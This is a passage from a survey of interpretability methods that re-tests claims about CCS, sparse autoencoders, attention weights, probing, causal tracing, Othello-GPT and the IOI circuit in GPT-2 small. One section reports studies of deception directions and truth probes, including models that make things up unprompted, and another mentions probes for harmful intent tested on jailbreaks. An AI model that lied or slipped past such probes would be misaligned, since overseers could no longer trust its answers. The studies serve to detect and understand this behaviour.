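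These results overturn the claim that logical consistency identifies a model's knowledge, but not the more modest claim that researchers can often recover correct answers from activations without labels. Roger's experiments also support the more modest claim, since a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes.

A later comparison partly restored support for the consistency term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested CCS on Meta's Llama-2-7B, reading activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the median over repeated runs for CCS.

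| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

PCA performs as well as CCS on activations taken at the answer word. On activations taken at the full stop, PCA is close to guessing on three of the five datasets, while CCS does almost as well as before. PCA can find only the largest source of variation, which at the answer word is often the contrast between true and false. The earlier comparisons took activations at the end of texts that finished with the answer, where PCA does best.

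Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on each half of the loss alone. At the answer word, the confidence term did nearly as well as the full method on most datasets (98% on cities, 94% on Amazon reviews). With the consistency term alone, accuracy fell to 70% and 67%. They explain that a direction in which the activations barely vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean. Consistency is therefore informative only relative to how much the activations vary. When they rewrote the objective to account for this, it matched CCS, including at the full stop, and didn't depend on random starting weights. The idea behind the consistency term was partly right, but the original loss expressed it poorly.

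None of this solves the problem of distractors. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 models, with random probes among their baselines. In one test, a method had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 when the distractor was extra punctuation and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. This suggests that the damage depends on how prominent the distractor is to the model.

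They also used LIAR, a collection of political claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, the answers from nearly every method, including a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, had likewise found that both CCS and a probe trained on labels failed to generalise in basic ways.

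### How much of the model an SAE keeps

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted far more research than CCS, and for some time researchers judged them mainly by measures that involved no rival method. One was "loss recovered". A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability it gave to the correct next token), so lower is better. To test an SAE, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the loss again:

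loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq objected that this scale makes SAEs look better than they are. One of the replies gives an example in which the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and zeroing the activations raises it to 13. The SAE has then recovered 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. But a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, and at a loss of 3 this is only 5%. The score is high because the SAE is compared with a model whose residual stream has been wiped out, which almost anything would beat.

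Each further reduction in loss also takes many times more computing power as models improve, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 means a much larger drop in ability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq therefore proposed measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. The best result Bushnaq knew of was for GPT-4's SAE, reported as a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs would score between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the GPT-4 figure as a reason to adjust the language model to fit its SAE.

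Computing power is a less misleading scale, but it is awkward to use because it requires knowing how well smaller models of the same family perform. It also doesn't measure meaning. Bushnaq notes that the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly but explain nothing. One commenter guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the loss and suggested judging them by how much they help with practical tasks.

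### Probing with SAEs

Classification was an obvious task to try with SAEs. An ordinary probe has to find a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If an SAE has isolated the concept in one of its latents, a probe that uses the latents should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by bad examples. In November 2024, Kantamneni, Engels and other researchers reported in a forum post subtitled "Absolutely Something!" that SAE probes seemed to help when there were fewer than about 100 training examples or when some labels were wrong.

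Three months later, largely the same group withdrew most of this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 classification datasets and tested four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They also changed the comparison. For each dataset, they considered several ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and picked the one that did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and measured whether the chosen method did better on the test data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the candidates brought no consistent improvement.

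This procedure removes the advantage of having SAEs of many sizes and sparsities to choose from. If a researcher tries ten equally good probes and reports the best test score, it will usually beat a single rival's score by luck alone. Including several ordinary methods gives both sides the same chance of a lucky score, and choosing on validation data keeps that luck out of the test score.

Other apparent benefits of SAEs also shrank when the researchers tried simpler methods, although the original SAE results held up. SAE latents had helped them spot mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, but ordinary probes gave similar results. SAE probes that combined information from every token had looked promising compared with ordinary probes that read only the last token, but most of that advantage disappeared once the ordinary probes could use every token too.

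Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a worse result for SAEs in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and also tested them on kinds of prompts that were absent from training, including jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it generalised distinctly worse than the ordinary probe. SAEs might have been expected to generalise well, since a latent for "harmful request" shouldn't depend on superficial quirks of the training prompts.

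The team considered whether the SAEs did poorly because standard SAEs are trained on general web text rather than conversations. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded some of the relevant information. The team gave SAE research lower priority but did not call SAEs useless. Its experiment tested one concept that a linear probe detects very easily, so it is good evidence that SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting that concept, but weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

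### Steering and AxBench

SAEs were also known for steering. In 2024, Anthropic showed that raising one latent's activation made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asked. *AxBench*, a benchmark published in January 2025 by Wu and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, compares SAE steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers.

The model receives an ordinary instruction while the method under test pushes it towards a concept. GPT-4o then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

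score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. One steered model, asked how to say "good evening" in French, answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. The answer was rated 2 for the concept (alcohol), 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives an overall score of 1.5. Another, asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended the Forbidden City. This answer included the concept (China) but didn't address the question, so it scored 0.

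On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored about 0.6. Depending on the layer, SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19, and a simple steering vector, made by subtracting one average activation from another, scored 0.16 or 0.32, so it also beat the SAEs. The result looks even worse for SAEs because the benchmark took its concepts from existing descriptions of SAE latents, so it tested only concepts that an SAE supposedly had.

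Those descriptions were also a weakness of the test, because they summarise the texts on which a latent is active, and a latent that responds to a concept may do little to produce it. Later in 2025, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave each latent an input score, for how well it matches the texts that activate it, and an output score, for how strongly it pushes the model towards related words. Few latents scored highly on both. Excluding latents with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold, making it competitive with some of the supervised methods.

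Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions altogether, using as labels the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. They ran posts from eleven of the site's forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and measured how well each latent's activity across a post predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 uses and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

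They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas by their account *AxBench* had used one strength for all of them. They tried 20 strengths, with 20 answers at each, and used cross-validation, which chooses the strength on some answers and scores it on others. With both changes, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score reported in *AxBench* and matched it on several forums.

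Part of the improvement does come from better latents. The latents chosen by Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure steered better than randomly chosen ones when both used the original descriptions. Excluding latents with low output scores made only a modest difference in their setting, as did the sparsity of the SAE. They developed the procedure on layer 32 and some of the forums, and it also worked on layer 17 and on held-out forums, but not on another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

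Prompting still did better, and its score rose as well, probably because "baseball" is an easier concept to work with than a typical SAE description. The LoRA comparison therefore needs caution, since the LoRA figure comes from the original, harder concepts. LoRA might also improve if it only had to make a model talk about baseball. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the same labels, so most of the remaining gap comes from steering's effect on the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage and don't recommend it for products.

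GPT-4o's ratings also contained some errors. When a model steered with a latent labelled "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, GPT-4o gave it 0 for the concept. But such errors could lower any method's score, and a small trial with Danish students gave no clear sign that GPT-4o favoured one method over another.

The re-tests therefore narrow the conclusion of *AxBench*. SAEs steer badly when researchers rely on automatic descriptions and use the same steering strength for every latent. They steer considerably better when researchers choose latents with labelled data and tune the strength for each one. No reply so far has overturned the finding that prompting works best.

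### Putting activations into words

Another group of methods uses a language model to describe activations in plain English. The researcher takes an activation from a target model, inserts it into a second model, the verbaliser, and asks the verbaliser a question such as "Which country is this about?" A correct answer seems to show what the target model was representing.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, gave the verbaliser the target model's input text instead of the target model's activations. On the benchmarks that earlier papers had used, it did about as well as it did with activations. Suppose the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and a verbaliser given the activations answers "France". It may have read "France" in the activation, or it may have recognised only the Eiffel Tower and supplied the country from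 its own knowledge. In the second case, the answer is not evidence of what the target model knows.

A tie on such a benchmark shows only that the benchmark can't detect whether the verbaliser used the target's knowledge. A better test uses facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments of this kind and found that the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge rather than the target's. The original accuracy figures were real, but they were weak evidence that these methods read a model's internal knowledge.

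### What makes a baseline fair

The simplest requirement for a fair comparison is that every method gets the same information. A probe that reads every token has an advantage over one that reads only the last, as does a method with labelled data over one without. Scoring can also give a method information. Reversing a CCS probe's answers when most are wrong uses the test labels, so a random probe's answers have to be reversed under the same rule. Effort should also be equal, so if one method's strength is tuned for every concept, the others need the same amount of tuning.

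A fair baseline also has to match the claim. Prompting is the right comparison for someone who wants a model to talk about baseball, because they would otherwise use a prompt. It is a poor test of whether a latent represents baseball, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting could outperform steering with the latent even if the latent's label were exactly right. For the claim that a method reveals something hidden inside a model, the important baseline is one that uses only the text.

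The result of a comparison can also depend on the setting. PCA seemed to fully replace CCS until Schouten and Bloem repeated the comparison one token to the right. A tie in one setting may mean that the task was too easy to separate the methods, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs would be expected to help.

By these standards, the question of SAE steering is still open. Researchers who use labels to choose a latent could use the same labels to compute a steering vector directly, from posts with and without the "baseball" tag. If that vector steered as well as the latent when tuned over the same 20 strengths, the SAE would have contributed nothing to the result. Jørgensen and Hansen did not include this comparison.

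## Correlational claims put to an intervention test

A method can beat random networks and simpler methods and still pick up information the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls inferring use from a probe's results alone an estimand/claim mismatch, meaning that the quantity researchers measure isn't the one their claim is about. The mismatch can also occur with interventions, if researchers treat the answer to one causal question as the answer to another.

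### Attention weights

Before transformers took over, many text classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along as they go. Such a network produces a list of numbers hₜ for each word. An attention layer then gives every word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the prediction. If "waste" had a large weight in a negative film review, they took that word to be the reason the network classified the review as negative.

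Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in the prediction when they deleted each word. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the IMDb figure was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrence causes the low correlations, because a recurrent network's representation of each word already contains information from the words around it.

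They also expected different attention weights to give a different prediction. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and the prediction often barely moved. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01, which meant the model was still nearly certain that the review was negative. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where the evidence was in a few telltale words and moving the weights did change the prediction.

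Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the replacement weights. A network learns its attention parameters jointly with the rest, so weights chosen by hand for one text may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

They began by training networks with equal weights on every word. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention contributes almost nothing there, so shuffling it can't settle the dispute. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For the datasets where attention seemed to matter, they trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions with different attention, minimising

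difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

These networks did learn clearly different weights without losing accuracy, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a basic classifier that sees every word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with the second network's. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words were useful, and the alternative weights mostly did not. (On records of anaemia patients, the two did equally well.)

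Both sides eventually agreed that a classifier can often reach the same prediction with quite different attention weights, so a heat map isn't the only faithful explanation of that prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the network's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a text may support several explanations. This narrows the original claim to something like "attention is a rough guide to which words are useful".

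The evidence also covers a limited range of tasks. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate centred on text classification, where random attention does little harm, whereas equal weights make translation much worse. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second network with different attention worked for classification but not for question answering or natural language inference. Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and checks the explanation by deleting the highest-weighted sentences, which at least tests whether those sentences matter.

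### Probes and what a model uses

Control tasks detect probes that memorise their labels. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied a different problem, where a probe correctly reads a property that the network does not need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on a network trained on this data still identified tense in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

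Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense in a network of this type fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that were pure noise for the task.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on the activations themselves. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used. For a probe with a single direction w, the new activation is

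h − (w·h / w·w) w

which no longer varies along w. They then trained another probe on the result, removed its directions as well, and continued until a probe did no better than always giving the commonest label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. BERT could see each word it had to predict, so it started at 94%.

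| Property | Commonest label | Probe | Directions removed | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11 | 76 | 738 | 7 | 12 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13 | 90 | 585 | 12 | 56 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 32 | 92 | 264 | 62 | 90 |
| Named entity | 86 | 94 | 133 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of phrase | 59 | 85 | 36 | 94 | 94 |
| End of phrase | 59 | 83 | 22 | 94 | 94 |

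Phrase boundaries are the clearest case. A probe identified them with accuracy about 25 points above guessing, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point.

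They also report that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with the damage from removing a property, across the six properties tested (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with six properties only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant. Raw accuracy also overstates decodability for properties with one very common label, such as named entities. If decodability is instead measured as the probe's margin over always guessing the most common label, the table gives a rank correlation with damage of 0.77. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. So the experiment overturns the inference that the model uses any property a probe can read, but it doesn't show that readability and use are unrelated.

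Barez and colleagues add that amnesic probing assumes that the removal takes out only the target property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving BERT the labels back and retraining the output step. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those relations had also removed other information.

A probe can also perform poorly on activations that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the image patches that showed the objects, but patching those activations changed the answer. In the final layer, a probe read the count well but patching had no effect, apparently because the network had already passed the count to the position from which it produces the answer. Choosing the layer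 with the best probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where these activations affect the answer.

### Class-selective neurons

Image networks contain neurons that respond mostly to one class of picture, such as cats. Researchers had often singled these neurons out, on the natural assumption that they were important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the assumption with the measure

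selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and b its average on all the others. A neuron with averages of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

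These figures concern overall performance. In a network with 1,000 classes, removing a neuron that only cats depend on could make the network misclassify every cat yet reduce overall accuracy by just 0.1 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did. The difference in overall accuracy was small. The claim that selective neurons matter most to the network as a whole was overturned, but a narrower claim about particular classes survived.

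Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to ablation because if ten neurons carry the same information, removing one does nothing. Instead, they added average selectivity to the training loss and trained networks to have more or less of it. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. On CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%, while increasing it made every model worse. These results show that networks can learn to do without selective neurons, but not whether an ordinary network uses the ones it has. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important in the first few passes through the data.

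### Causal tracing and factual recall

In the best-known episode of this kind, the original evidence was already causal. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
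2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen token and layer.

The effect of that activation is

P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when the model reads the subject's last token.

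They tested this by changing a fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a list of neuron activations k (the key) retrieves an output v = Wk (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* by averaging the neurons' activations at "Needle" over several texts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without altering its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally, it changes the matrix:

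W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W_new by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the key for the Space Needle now retrieves Paris. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the edit's effect on other facts small.

On GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the question was reworded. When Meng and colleagues edited the model to make Pierre Curie a physician, its answer for Robert Millikan's field stayed the same. On average, edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, much as tracing had suggested, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation.

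In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with edit success for individual facts. If tracing locates the fact about the Space Needle at layer 17, an edit for that fact should work best near layer 17. They traced and edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at several layers each. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

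The gain was small partly because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and there the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 points. It helped most when the edit closely imitated tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, it was best to edit an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing result.

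Hase and colleagues overturned the claim that tracing shows which layer to edit for a given fact. This also invalidated an argument that relied on the claim, since a successful edit at a layer can't confirm that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit at one can override what the others contribute. The result is less surprising because Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

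The tracing measurements are still evidence of where information about a fact passes through the model, although, as with most patching, the design of the intervention matters. ROME's edits also work, and Hase and colleagues credit tracing with helping to reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME does better on average than at other tokens. They consider both tracing and editing valid experiments for different questions.

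### The board in Othello-GPT

In some cases, interventions supported the correlational evidence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. Li and colleagues asked whether the model represented the state of the board internally.

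Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

"Emergent World Representations" then adjusted the Othello model's activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour. If the model uses the board state that the probe decodes, its predicted moves should now be legal on the altered board. Almost all were, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the adjustment.

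Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the conclusion about form was wrong. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and this information is linear. Write m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and s = 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Counting black as 1 and white as −1, a disc's colour is

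colour = s × m

A linear probe can add numbers from the activation but can't multiply them, so it can't compute the colour even when both s and m are present. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the labels, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding a vector was now enough to flip a disc, with an average error of 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same coding, even in a one-layer version of the model.

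The re-test therefore upheld the claim that the model has a board representation and uses it, and overturned the claim that the representation is nonlinear. The error came from the researchers' choice of labels, which matched how people see the board. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the model often has the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has a shortcut as well. It still uses the board in these positions, since changing the board representation changed the moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned similar board features, which could be recovered with up to 99% accuracy.

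### Truth, deception and feature labels

Recent work has applied the same tests to properties that matter more for safety. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separates lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer 93% of the time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, adding the direction did not make an honest model lie coherently, and subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. Eight attempts on one small model are too few for a general conclusion, but they do show that the direction does not reliably turn lying on or off in this model.

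A null result can also come from how the test was set up. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the true answer perfectly from a model that was giving false ones, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction had no consistent effect. As the paper notes, the model gave no truthful answers in those trials to begin with, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthful answers. The pushes were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical size of an activation.

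*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) includes random directions as a control and gives a more positive result. On prompts where the model made things up without being told to, its average deception score was 6.2. Subtracting any one of four deception directions at strength 0.5 lowered the score to between 1.0 and 2.3, while random directions left it between 4.5 and 7.0, so the deception directions do affect behaviour. But subtracting one of them at strength 1.5 raised the score to 35.8, so subtracting more of a "deception" direction doesn't reliably make a model more honest.

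*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. Some were important both to the probe and, by a gradient estimate, to the model's own true-or-false answer. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Part of this gap is expected, because the gradient estimate had already selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. The effect on the probe is stronger evidence, since removing the probe-only features shifted its reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The features that most affect a truth probe's reading may therefore have little effect on the model's answer. Removing the shared features mostly changed "true" answers to "false" and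 didn't make the model more accurate.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where or how to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but the intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct a medical model's mistakes by steering. Two quite different sets of directions identified the type of mistake about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against about 35% for a random control), so accuracy gave no basis for choosing between them.

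The labels on SAE latents have the same weakness, as the steering re-tests showed, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists among their known faults that they miss effects on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends treating such labels, and plain-English descriptions of activations, as candidates until an intervention confirms them. One successful intervention may not be enough, because earlier findings cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) show that the effect of steering can change with the wording of the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

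## How the choice of intervention changed circuit findings

The components that look important can also depend on which part of the model a researcher patches, what they put in its place and how they score the result. Much of the evidence for this comes from one circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers have re-tested many times.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, John, appears twice. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does it. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They tested it on sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

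A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs of failure on this task in GPT-2 small's sparse features, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Its figure may be lower because it requires "Mary" to score higher than every other token, not just "John".

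Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Detects that the name has occurred before, and where |
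| Induction | Second "John" | Does the same, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Unlike in ordinary activation patching, the replacement reached only the later components they had chosen. When they chose the final logits, three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), the name movers, stood out as helping the right answer. They then patched the signals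 that determine where the name movers attend, and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. They also tested what each class of head does. For example, the name a name mover attended to was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. This score covers only the attention heads, because they left the MLPs running. The model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

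A high faithfulness score was also fairly easy to get. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that they still perform alike. The 26-head circuit did much better than the simpler one when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was already incomplete by the paper's own standard.

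### Noise or swapped names

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise. Other researchers replace it with a similar subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on factual recall and IOI.

For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs' effect around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' account. Swapping in a different subject produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, swapping gave the sharper peak, so noise does not always exaggerate the effect.

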